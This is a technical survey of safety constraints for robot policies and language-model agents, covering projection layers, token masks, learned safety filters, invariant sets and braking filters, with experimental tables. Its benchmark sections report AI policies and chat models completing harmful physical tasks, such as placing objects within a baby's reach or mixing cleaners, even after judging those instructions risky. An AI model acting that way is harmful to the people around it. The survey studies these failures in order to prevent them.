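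The formula also requires that, for every input, some output satisfies all the constraints, and that the rows of $A$ are independent, since otherwise $AA^\top$ has no inverse. The independence requirement is quite restrictive. For an arm with seven joints, a speed limit on each joint uses all seven independent rows, so the formula cannot handle an additional limit on the hand's vertical speed. ATACOM can handle more constraints than there are joints, as it did in air hockey, because only the constraints at their limits have to be independent.

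Affine limits describe a convex set, whereas the positions on either side of a glass do not form one. Min and Azizan get around this by constraining velocities. In any given state, a control barrier condition is an affine limit on the command, even if the obstacle has a curved edge. They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to pass two elliptical obstacles:

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time (ms) |
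|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 |
| Penalty during training | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Barrier filter on a standard controller | 948 | 0 | 579 |

The violations add up over a run. The barrier filter had a higher cost because it only stays close to a controller designed without the obstacles in mind, while HardNet was trained to lower the cost of the whole run.

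Later work covers other shapes. *SOC-Net* (2026) exactly satisfies second-order cone constraints, such as a limit on the length of a velocity vector, whatever the network's parameters. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles general nonlinear constraints by repeatedly solving linear approximations, but it guarantees compliance only to within a chosen tolerance and under regularity conditions. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) notes that such iterations can take up most of a network's running time on large problems.

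### Masks for discrete actions and tool calls

Some automated systems act by writing text, as when a language-model agent sends a command to a database. The agent writes the command one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. A *mask* sets the score of every forbidden token to $-\infty$, so its probability is exactly zero.

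*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes masks as the safety mechanism for such agents. It defines the permitted set through yes-or-no tests on complete actions, such as whether a database command only reads data. Its safe policy is the original policy restricted to that set and rescaled, which is the distribution $q_C$ that CS-Pi also targets. The framework implements this policy with a token mask, which generally produces a different distribution.

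Suppose an agent may query either of two tables. It opens with the customer table (A) 90% of the time, but only 1% of its continuations from there avoid the private columns. It opens with a summary table (B) 10% of the time, and all of those continuations are permitted. Restricting the policy to complete permitted queries gives

$$P(A \mid \text{permitted}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 8\%$$

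A mask allows both openings because each has at least one permitted continuation. The agent therefore still picks A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to write queries that it would otherwise hardly ever write.

Cao and colleagues say that their method preserves the order of preference among safe actions. Their formula does, but the mask can change that order. Suppose A has one permitted continuation, which the original policy writes with probability 0.009, and B has ten, each with probability 0.01. The original policy is slightly more likely to write any given continuation of B than the one from A. Under the mask, the continuation of A has probability 0.9, while each continuation of B still has 0.01.

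Every query is permitted in both cases, so the difference affects only how sensible the output is. To correct it, the program would have to weight each token by the chance that the finished query will be permitted, as Nguyen and colleagues' formula does for a robot's chunks. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that computing this chance exactly is generally impractical because it involves all possible continuations. Rejection sampling avoids this computation and would need about nine draws here, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of draws has no upper limit in general.

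The size of the distortion varies a lot. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between the two distributions for a language model writing formulas under 14 grammars, and found values from 0.006 to 0.52 nats. They then trained a small network to use the grammar checker's state to estimate the chance of a valid finish. Reweighting the allowed tokens by this estimate lowered the divergence for 11 of the 14 grammars. The mask stays in place, so a bad estimate can't let a forbidden token through.

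A mask needs a test for whether an unfinished command can still become a permitted one. This problem is solved for formal grammars, and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation after some preprocessing. A grammar can allow only commands that read data. But Cao and colleagues also give a ban on leaking personal information as an example, and whether a query leaks it may depend on what the database contains. Having a test for finished commands doesn't guarantee one for unfinished commands. The program must also let the agent finish, because a length limit can cut off a valid command.

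### When no action is permitted

All three designs assume that some permitted action exists. Suppose a gripper is between two people, already at the minimum allowed distance from both. The person on the left walks towards it at 20 cm per second, and the person on the right moves away at 10 cm per second. The gripper must move right at 20 cm per second or more to keep its distance from the first person, and at 10 cm per second or less to keep its distance from the second, so no speed is permitted.

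ATACOM's basic formula then returns a least-squares compromise of 15 cm per second, which breaks each rule by 5 cm per second. Liu and colleagues attribute collisions at medium speed in the simulation with ten obstacles to this kind of conflict, in which several constraints were active and no action could satisfy them all. A barrier filter that solves a quadratic program finds no solution in these cases, so it needs a separate fallback.

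HardNet's formula still returns a number when the limits conflict, as they do with a lower limit of 20 and an upper limit of 10. If the network proposes less than 10, the output is 20, and if it proposes more than 20, the output is 10. The network's proposal determines which person the gripper gets too close to, and the output doesn't show that the limits conflict. Engineers therefore need a separate check that the limits are compatible.

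If a mask rules out every token, every score is $-\infty$ and the softmax divides zero by zero. An exact mask can fail this way only at the first token, because it allows a token only if the sequence can still be completed in a permitted way.

| Design | What engineers must know beforehand | Result if nothing is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| ATACOM | Differentiable constraints, the state, and a model of the robot's motion | A compromise that breaks some constraints |
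| HardNet | Affine limits for every input, with independent rows | An output that breaks a limit without warning |
| Token mask | A test for whether an unfinished text can still become permitted | No valid probabilities, so the program needs a fallback |

Designers of a language-model agent can easily add an action that is always permitted, such as reporting that it can't carry out the request. A robot may have no such action. In the example, the gripper breaks the rule about the person on the left even if it stops. The robot's designers would have to choose constraints that always leave at least one permitted action that the motors can carry out, and Liu and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

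## Actions that are physically possible but unsafe

ATACOM, HardNet and token masks keep actions inside a set that someone defined in advance. Whether this prevents harm depends on how well the set matches the actions that are harmless. Premise 2 of the argument for safety by construction, that feasible actions are harmless, assumes such a match for the feasible set.

An action is *feasible* if it is physically possible, *demonstrated* if it appears in the training data for a similar situation, and *permitted* if it satisfies the written constraints. It is *safe* if it causes no unacceptable harm, either now or by making later harm unavoidable. When the outcome depends on luck, an action is unsafe if its chance of causing harm is unacceptably high, even if it caused no harm on one occasion.

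Suppose that the only written rule is to keep the cup 5 cm from any glass, and that the demonstrators recorded ordinary kitchen chores. All the actions below are feasible:

| Action | Demonstrated | Permitted | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup round the glass at a distance of 10 cm | yes | yes | yes |
| Pour bleach smoothly into a bucket of acidic cleaner | no | yes | no |
| Carry a full kettle over a sleeping baby, as a hurried demonstrator once did | yes | yes | no |
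| Set the cup down gently 3 cm from the glass | no | no | yes |
| Keep still when told to hand a knife to a baby | no | yes | yes |

A robot arm that pours acid into a bucket of bleach releases chlorine gas, but its joint angles, forces and clearances can be identical to those when it pours water into the same bucket. A test based only on these quantities has to accept both pours or reject both, so modelling feasibility more accurately will not separate them. Software agents have the same problem, since a mask that allows only read-only commands also allows a command that reads a stranger's medical records.

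### How unsafe behaviour gets into the data

Premise 2, read more charitably, is that demonstrated actions are harmless. This can be false when demonstrators take risks and get lucky. If carrying the kettle by the shortcut spills water 2% of the time, 50 demonstrations of the shortcut have a 36% chance of containing no spill. A robot that copies the shortcut perfectly and uses it 100 times a day will spill water about twice a day.

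Recording conditions can also hide the risk completely. For example, if the demonstrators use an empty bottle, nothing can spill however far they tilt it. A policy that copies those motions may spill the contents of a full bottle.

Engineers often train only on successful runs, which can make a policy more likely to choose unsafe actions. Suppose demonstrators use a careful route half the time and a risky one half the time. The careful route succeeds in 80% of runs and takes too long in the rest. The risky route succeeds in 95% and causes an accident in the other 5%. Keeping only the successes raises the risky route's share of the data from 50% to 54%. It also removes every recording of an accident, while near misses remain in the data as successes.

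Labels for harm would help, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *HazardArena* that standard manipulation datasets consist mainly of completed tasks and rarely show what a robot should avoid. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. The rice-pouring experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* counted a spill of five or fewer visible grains as safe. Labels can miss harm even when a simulator registers every contact. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained their models on labels that counted collisions during the braking after an action but not during the action itself. They corrected the labels before the final tests.

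Removing all the unsafe recordings may not be enough either, as the tests of Safe Diffusion Q-learning showed.

### Familiar commands that the robot never mastered

A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, so its training includes commands that it never learned to carry out. Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish "out of training distribution" from "out of safe distribution" in *CMP*. Their controller takes a path for the hand of a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, and moves the legs and arm together to follow it. In simulation, an earlier controller called UMI-on-Legs survived only 85.3% of runs with commands like those in its training. A detector that flags only unfamiliar commands would have missed the failures in the other 14.7%.

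Their method, Competence Manifold Projection, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the robot's state $s$ and the commanded path into a list $z$ of six numbers, and the controller chooses its motion from $s$ and $z$.
2. A second network estimates $W(s,z)$, the probability that the robot never fails if it commits to $z$ now and receives the best possible commands afterwards. It learns from practice runs, with a target of 0 at a failure and 1 if the robot reaches the time limit.
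3. Training moves commands with a low $W$ away from the origin, so a long $z$ indicates danger.
4. In use, the program shortens any $z$ whose length exceeds a chosen radius $R$:

$$z_{\text{safe}} = z\cdot\min\big(1,\; R/\|z\|\big)$$

With $R=2$, a command of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its length and keeps its direction. The hope is that the robot then attempts a milder version of the same thing, such as a small turn instead of a lunge to the side. The survival rates over 7,000 simulated commands of each type were:

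| Controller | Familiar commands | Targets behind the robot | Faulty position estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMI-on-Legs | 85.3% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| Neural barrier function | 95.9% | 7.1% | 19.8% |
| CMP, $R=100$ | 94.9% | 5.1% | 16.1% |
| CMP, $R=2$ | 94.7% | 46.9% | 40.3% |
| CMP, $R=1$ | 84.2% | 82.5% | 56.7% |

A radius of 100 is so large that it probably shortens almost nothing, yet survival on familiar commands was as good as with $R=2$. The improvement over UMI-on-Legs on those commands therefore seems to come from the new training. The shortening helps with unfamiliar commands, partly because the robot doesn't fully follow them. With $R=2$, its hand was on average 79 cm from targets behind it. Simply clipping the commands gave higher survival on those targets, at 90.2%, but only 33.0% when the robot had to follow familiar paths in reverse, compared with 65.2% for CMP.

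The real robot survived 42 of 45 trials. In one failure the network had overestimated safety, and in two the shortened command was still unsafe. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantee-like wording is meant statistically, and that the method complements external safety monitors without replacing them. They also define failure narrowly. A run fails if the body or arm touches the ground, so a robot that stays on its feet while carrying out a harmful command counts as safe.

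### Learning a hazard that has no formula

A fall is easy to define as contact with the ground. Nobody has a usable formula for the joint angles at which an open bag of sweets will spill, because that depends on how the plastic folds and where the sweets lie. A *latent safety filter* learns the constraint from examples instead. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, set out the procedure:

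1. Record the robot's camera images and actions, including some failures, and train a *world model*. Its encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ after an action.
2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a function $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
3. Compute a value for each latent state. Leaving out a discount factor that helps training, it satisfies

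$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

4. In use, predict the latent state that the policy's next action leads to. If its value is above a small threshold, execute the action. Otherwise, switch to a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value.

The value is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the bag is tilted but nothing has fallen out, so $\ell(z)=0.4$, and even the best action leads to a state with value $-0.1$. Then $V(z)=-0.1$, so a spill is already unavoidable. The filter has to intervene before the value falls below zero.

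*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tests such a filter on a simulated vehicle whose safe starting states can be computed exactly. The filter's fallback policy was tested from 250 states where a perfect controller could avoid failure. It succeeded from 240 of them using camera images, while a version given the true state succeeded from 246. Both versions learned their values with the same tools, so the paper attributes any shortfall of the camera version to the quality of its world model.

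### What becomes of the guarantee

If the constraint and the dynamics were exact, a robot with this filter would never fail when starting from a state with a positive value. With learned models, the same reasoning proves only that the robot avoids what the classifier labels as failure in the world model's predictions.

A world model's predictions can be badly wrong outside its training data. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden region. When the model had to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger. They therefore train several prediction networks and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. They set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, but the resulting guarantee only limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation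 as unfamiliar, not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how conservative the filter is during use, based on the prediction errors observed so far.

Sometimes the images don't contain the relevant information at all. In another experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before it overheated. With an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded in all of them.

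Conformal calibration can restore a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee may average over very different hazards. Mootz and colleagues studied a ball that moves through a simulated maze in which a block appears at a random place. They calibrated a filter to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. In tests it accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's latent state did not retain its position, and a filter must treat two scenes alike if its input is the same for both. The filter also refused 30% of safe actions.

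A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels kept the block's position. With the same calibration, its filter accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and rejected 16% of safe actions. The bound requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, and the calibration data contained only random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's actions for future work.

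Another approach infers the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, by looking for high-reward behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that an idealised version of this approach recovers the states from which failure is *inevitable*, not the failures themselves. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which the car can't avoid the tree, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish those states from the collision itself.

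A constraint learned from one robot can allow unsafe actions on another. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m. A constraint learned from the first car would let the second drive at 10 m/s to within 7 m of a tree, which is too close to stop. If stopping is the only way to avoid the tree, a crash is then certain.

If a robot can stop instantly, the two sets are the same, and learning from demonstrations can work well. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which a barrier function trained on the inferred constraint came very close to one trained on the true labels. But the inferred constraint also ruled out safe areas far from the obstacle, because the demonstrators had never gone there.

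### Benchmarks of harmful tasks

Chen and colleagues built HazardArena to test whether vision-language-action models carry out tasks that are physically valid but harmful. Each harmful task has a safe twin that requires nearly the same motion, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot instead of a power socket. A policy that fails the harmful task may have detected the danger if it completes the safe twin, but it may just lack the skill if it fails both.

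They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on safe demonstrations only and ran it on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, and harmless substitutes replaced the other hazards. They then repeated the test with a policy whose training also included examples of refusal, in which the arm approaches and then withdraws. The completion rates were:

| Task | Safe version | Harmful version | Harmful version after refusal training |
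|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaners | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Without refusal training, the policy completed harmful tasks almost as often as safe ones, although its training included no harmful demonstrations. The lower rate for mixing cleaners doesn't show caution, because an arm can start the harmful procedure and fail by dropping the bottle. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also counted runs that came within one step of completing the harm. On the outlet task, the NORA policy completed the harmful version in 34% of runs and VLA-Adapter in 36%, but NORA came within one step of completing it in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

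Refusal training worked very well here without reducing success on the safe tasks. But the refusal examples came from the same family of scenarios as the tests, so the result is little evidence of how well the training works on hazards nobody thought to include. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and harmful versions looked most alike.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models in 91 simulated household scenes where any completion of the task does harm, such as closing a microwave door on a cat. The simulator has no fire, so a run counts as harmful if it produces a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The models almost never refrained from acting. The released version of $\pi_{0.5}$ caused harm in 19.0% of the hazardous runs. After fine-tuning on demonstrations without hazards,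 it completed more of the safe control tasks but caused harm in 34.6% of the hazardous runs. OpenVLA caused harm in only 1.1%, but it completed none of the safe tasks.

General-purpose models that control the arm through motion tools did better, though they often failed to refuse instructions that they judged risky when asked directly. Claude Fable 5.2 judged 93.4% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked, but when it controlled the arm, it refused in 72.2% of runs and caused harm in 26.0%. GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% risky, refused in 56.8% of runs and caused harm in 39.2%. Across the twelve models tested, poisoning tasks led to harm most often, in 61.1% of runs. These tasks include putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, which can be done gently enough to satisfy any rule about collisions or force.

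### When a narrow guarantee is worth having

One reply is that no engineer expects a single constraint to prevent every harm, and that removing one class of accident is valuable. The maze experiment supports the second point, even though its filter was statistical. With the separate safety encoder, the share of runs that ended in a collision with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The ball reached its goal as often as it did without a filter. ATACOM's rules about the table and obstacles had a similar effect.

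The reply is strongest when the constraint describes the accident accurately and the robot can measure the relevant quantities. Engineers also have to keep the other safeguards. The survey by Kim and colleagues distinguishes physical, procedural, operational and semantic safety, the last of which covers hazardous instructions and misunderstood goals. A distance rule addresses only part of physical safety. If a company removes the human supervisor because the arm is "safe by construction", it may lose protection against the other kinds of failure.

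A narrow guarantee can also increase a different harm by making the robot more capable. On both benchmarks, policies that got better at safe tasks also completed more harmful ones. Suppose a filter prevents 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, and the robot now finishes those 50 tasks. If 2% of its instructions are harmful when carried out, the filter adds about one harmful completion. The filter is still worth having unless that completion is more than 50 times as bad as a collision, which it could be if the collisions only chip plates and the harmful task is mixing bleach with acid.

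## From permitted single actions to a safe run

Premise 3 of the argument for safety by construction is that harmless single actions add up to a harmless run. A car approaching a wall shows how this can fail. The car moves at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs $10^2/(2\times 5) = 10$ m to stop. When it is 9 m from the wall, accelerating, coasting and braking are all feasible, and none of them makes it hit the wall in the next tenth of a second. But the car will hit the wall whatever it does, at about 3.2 m/s even with full braking.

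The mistake came earlier, when the car was 10.5 m from the wall and could still have stopped. If it then coasted for a tenth of a second, it travelled 1 m and was left 9.5 m from the wall, too close to stop. A check that only tests for contact during the action would have allowed the coasting, even though it made a crash unavoidable.

### Control-invariant sets

Whether the car can still stop depends on its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$ together. It can stop if

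$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The states that satisfy this inequality form a *control-invariant set*, because full braking from any of them keeps the car in the set. As the car brakes, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance $v^2/10$ both shrink at rate $v$, so the difference between them stays constant until the car stops.

The set of states in which the car isn't touching the wall is not control-invariant, since it includes a car 9 m away at 10 m/s, which can't stop in time. Requiring a larger fixed distance doesn't solve the problem, because a car 20 m away at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. Barrier conditions also depend on the choice of set. A barrier on $d$ alone can require harder braking than the car can manage, whereas full braking always satisfies a barrier on $d - v^2/10$.

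Once engineers know such a set, they can build a filter that works like a latent safety filter but with an exact test. The car executes an action only if the action would leave it in the set, and otherwise it brakes. At 10.5 m from the wall, the filter rejects coasting, so the car brakes. After a tenth of a second, it is moving at 9.5 m/s, is 9.53 m from the wall, and needs 9.03 m to stop.

With this filter, premise 3 holds by induction, as long as the wall doesn't move and the brakes work as assumed. Nobody has a formula this simple for a seven-joint arm working among people, so practical methods approximate the set or find a new stopping motion at every step.

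### Planners that run out of plans

Many controllers plan a short way ahead, execute the first action and then plan again. Such a controller is *recursively feasible* if having a permitted plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step.

Suppose the car's planner permits any plan that avoids the wall for the next second. At 9 m from the wall, the planner still finds a permitted plan, but about 0.4 seconds later it finds none. The first plan is permitted because the car would travel only 7.5 m in the next second under full braking.

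The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a control-invariant set, for example with the car standing still in front of the wall. After the car executes the first action, the rest of the old plan followed by standing still is a permitted new plan, so the planner can always fall back on it if it doesn't find a better one. At 10 m/s, the planner has to look at least two seconds ahead because the car takes that long to stop.

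### Small error rates over many steps

A policy without a fallback has to get every step right. Soh and Lim define a progress action as one that is physically valid and leaves the goal reachable in the steps that remain. Consider all the states from which the robot could still finish the task in $t$ steps, and let $\gamma_t$ be the policy's highest probability of choosing a progress action in any of them. Then for a run of $T$ steps

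$$P(\text{success}) \le \prod_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t$$

If every $\gamma_t$ is 0.99 and the run has 100 steps, the chance of success is at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Raising this bound to 99% requires each $\gamma_t$ to be about 99.99%. The bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, because each $\gamma_t$ is the policy's best chance at that step in any state it could be in. The topological and precision limits on continuous generators reduce the individual $\gamma_t$, which lowers the bound further.

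The bound is less severe when the robot has time to spare, because a detour still counts as progress and the factors can be very close to 1. Failed runs also include those in which the robot merely runs out of time, so the remaining 63% is not a collision rate. But violations compound in the same way. A policy with a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each chunk, regardless of what came before, completes 100 chunks without a violation in only 37% of runs.

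### What a noisy verifier can repair

One response is to sample several complete plans and check each before the robot moves. Soh and Lim analyse a planner that executes the first plan a verifier accepts and gives up after $q$ attempts. If the verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the planner executes an invalid plan with probability at most $q\varepsilon$.

Suppose that 37% of plans are valid, and that the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of invalid plans and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones. Each attempt then has a 33% chance of producing a valid plan that the verifier accepts, and a 0.6% chance of producing an invalid plan that it accepts. With up to ten attempts, the planner returns a valid plan about 97% of the time, so even an imperfect verifier helps a lot.

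If each step has a 99% chance of being valid, only about one 1,000-step plan in 23,000 is valid. The verifier still accepts 1% of the invalid ones, so more than 99% of the plans it accepts are invalid. Extra attempts don't help, because each is another chance to accept an invalid plan. A perfect verifier would reject every invalid plan, but the planner would need about 23,000 attempts on average to produce a valid one.

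Soh and Lim recommend checking shorter pieces. If the planner splits the 1,000 steps into ten pieces and verifies each one as above, the chance of a valid run rises to about 70%. This assumes that every accepted piece leaves the next one possible, which is recursive feasibility again. They also recommend using the verifier's feedback to steer later attempts. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the length of the run if each attempt multiplies the share of valid plans by a constant factor, but exponentially with the length if the share grows only as a fixed power of the number of attempts.

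Generating more plans doesn't help if the verifier makes the same error each time. A verifier that can't detect the glass behind the cup will accept every plan that hits the glass. The system also has to stay safe when the planner returns no plan. A car moving at 10 m/s, for example, must already have a stopping plan.

### Building the future into the choice of plan

Ioannidis and colleagues' main proposal is *learned viability filters*, which are networks trained from experience to predict whether a sampled plan will lead to success later. The planner discards samples with a low score. The researchers use these filters to plan footsteps for simulated humanoids that climb boxes, step over walls and avoid obstacles, and they can combine several filters for different hazards. For the car, such a network would have to learn the boundary $d = v^2/10$ from examples of stopping and crashing. The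 network is a noisy verifier, so it reduces failures without ruling them out.

A method's explicit model can support a stronger claim. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) assumes that the robot's dynamics are known up to a bounded error. Its method, DPCC, samples a batch of trajectories of states and actions. At every denoising step, it projects them onto the trajectories that satisfy the constraints and follow the model. The robot executes the first action of one trajectory, and DPCC then plans again.

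To allow for the model's error, DPCC uses *constraint tightening*, which means planning with a stricter constraint than the real one. The predicted distance of 7 cm was an example of this, since it allowed for a 2 cm error under the 5 cm rule. Errors can add up over a longer prediction, so later steps may need larger margins. The projection also assumes that some permitted trajectory exists, which is not true for the car at 9 m.

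*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) tested DPCC with and without tightening while evaluating its own method. A simulated arm had to reach a goal line in one scene with static obstacles and three with moving ones. Each scene was tested with three ways of choosing a trajectory from the batch, giving 12 comparisons. In 10 of them, tightening raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely, and the average across all 12 rose from 48% to 60%. With tightening, every run that reached the goal was safe in 10 of the 12 settings, compared with 3 without it.

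Most of the remaining failures with tightening were therefore runs that never reached the goal. Sayar and colleagues explain that a poor initial trajectory can stop the solver from finding a permitted one within its iteration limit. Their own method steers the samples away from obstacles and towards the goal before each projection. It reached 80% safe success in the static scene and between 87.5% and 100% in the other three, though each figure comes from only ten random seeds. The planner also received the obstacles' future positions, which a robot working near people would not have.

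Another approach keeps a backup plan, such as a stopping motion, ready at all times. If the policy ignores the backup planner when choosing its plan, it may keep proposing motions that have no backup, and the robot then keeps stopping. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), or JM2D, samples the plan and the backup together and favours pairs that are compatible. If there are two routes round the glass and only one leaves room to stop, joint sampling tends to pick that one from the start. The method needs only a score for each pair, not a gradient, so it works with backup planners that either find a solution or fail. The paper reports better task performance than conventional safety filters with no loss of safety.

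### Braking along the planned path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, apply the braking idea to diffusion policies that work next to people. Their filter, PACS, never changes the path that the policy chose. It only changes how fast the robot moves along it:

1. The policy outputs a chunk, and the program converts it into a series of waypoints for the joints.
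2. The program computes the fastest smooth trajectory through these waypoints that respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
3. At every safety step, it takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a stopping motion along the same path.
4. It calculates every position that the robot could occupy during this motion and every position that the person could reach in the same time.
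5. If the combined motion passes the safety test, the robot executes the short piece. Otherwise, it executes the last stopping motion that passed.

The robot starts with a verified stopping motion and replaces it only with another verified one, so it always has one available. This is the same induction as for the car, with standing still as the final safe state.

The fourth step is *set-based reachability analysis*. It assumes limits on the person's speed and acceleration, on the sensor's delay and error, and on how far the robot strays from its commanded motion. From these limits it computes regions that contain every possible outcome, without predicting what the person will do. Suppose a hand can move at up to 2 m/s, and the gripper is moving at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.2 seconds to stop. In that time the hand can cover 40 cm and the gripper covers 5 cm, so the robot needs a gap of at least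 45 cm, plus allowances for the errors. If the gripper moves at half that speed, it stops in half the time and the robot needs about 21 cm plus allowances.

PACS supports two safety tests, both based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The stricter one requires the robot to be stationary whenever contact is possible. The other allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. The limits in the experiments were 0.265 joules for a hand free to move, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving parts of the arm acted like a 5 kg mass, these limits would correspond to about 33, 7 and 2 cm per second.

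On a real Franka arm, the policies sorted blocks while a person took some of them away, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, attempted only the handover. Each row of the table is based on 30 runs per condition:

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Time in violation without filter | Time in violation with PACS |
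|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

Every run without the filter contained a violation, while none of the 120 filtered runs did. A violation means that contact was *possible* while the robot had too much energy, so the arm did not necessarily hit anybody. If the filtered runs were independent and had the same violation rate, these results would support an upper bound of about 2.5% on that rate. The proof gives a much stronger guarantee, but only if the assumed limits on speed, delay and error hold.

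### Corrections that create new failures

A filter can make the current action safe and still make later failures more likely. Suppose a person's hand approaches the gripper and a barrier filter pushes the arm sideways. The arm is now somewhere no demonstrator took it, because the demonstrators worked without a filter. The policy has to choose its next action from an unfamiliar image, and may choose badly.

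Römer and colleagues observed this in the sorting task. A barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region that the training data covered, and the policy then took several seconds to recover or did not recover. The success rate was 43% with the barrier filter and 80% with PACS. With 30 runs for each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.007$).

The difference was even larger in simulation, where a sphere moved across the table during three standard manipulation tasks. Average success was 4% with the barrier filter and 69% with PACS under the stricter safety test. It was 70% when PACS computed the same trajectories but never braked, so braking lowered success by only about one percentage point. A standard controller without a filter reached 91%. Römer and colleagues think most of that gap comes from small errors in converting the policy's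 hand positions into joint angles.

PACS avoids unfamiliar positions by staying on the planned path, but slowing down could be unfamiliar to the policy. Römer and colleagues therefore give their policies camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow arm looks much like a fast one. In simulation, the policies received the last two observations, from which a network could infer the speed, but braking still did little harm.

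The method has to process whole chunks for this to work. Earlier filters of this type accepted one target at a time and planned for the robot to stop there. When Römer and colleagues fed the actions to such a filter one by one, the success rate in simulation under the stricter test fell from 69% to 41%.

Because PACS stays on the path, it also cannot go around obstacles. If somebody leaves a glass on the path, the arm stops in front of it and waits. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles and leave replanning around stationary ones to future work. Stopping can also cause harm. An arm that freezes while pouring coffee keeps pouring, and a car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. For tasks like these, engineers have to find a safe final state other than standing still.

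### Between waypoints, and between plan and motion

A permitted plan may still lead to a motion that violates constraints, because many planners check constraints only at certain moments. The guarantee in D-SafeMPC, for example, applies only at the sampling instants.

Suppose a small cup moves in a straight line at 1 m/s and the planner checks its position every tenth of a second, or every 10 cm. The glass has a radius of 3 cm, so under the 5 cm rule the centre of the cup must stay 8 cm from the centre of the glass (ignoring the width of the cup). Let $t$ run from 0 at one check to 1 at the next. If both checks find the cup exactly 8 cm away, the squared distance minus the squared limit is

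$$g(t) = (10t-5)^2 + 39 - 64 = -100\,t(1-t)$$

This is zero at both checks and negative everywhere between them. Halfway between the checks, the cup is only 3.2 cm from the edge of the glass, but the planner has found no violation.

A larger margin solves the problem. Every point on a 10 cm path is within 5 cm of one end, so requiring a distance of 10 cm from the glass at every check guarantees at least 5 cm in between. GlobMP, the planner in *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026), avoids this extra margin by checking the whole interval. It describes the path with polynomials in time, so the function $g$ is also a polynomial, and tests whether $g$ is non-negative at every instant. If it isn't, GlobMP finds the times at which the violation is worst and adjusts the curve.

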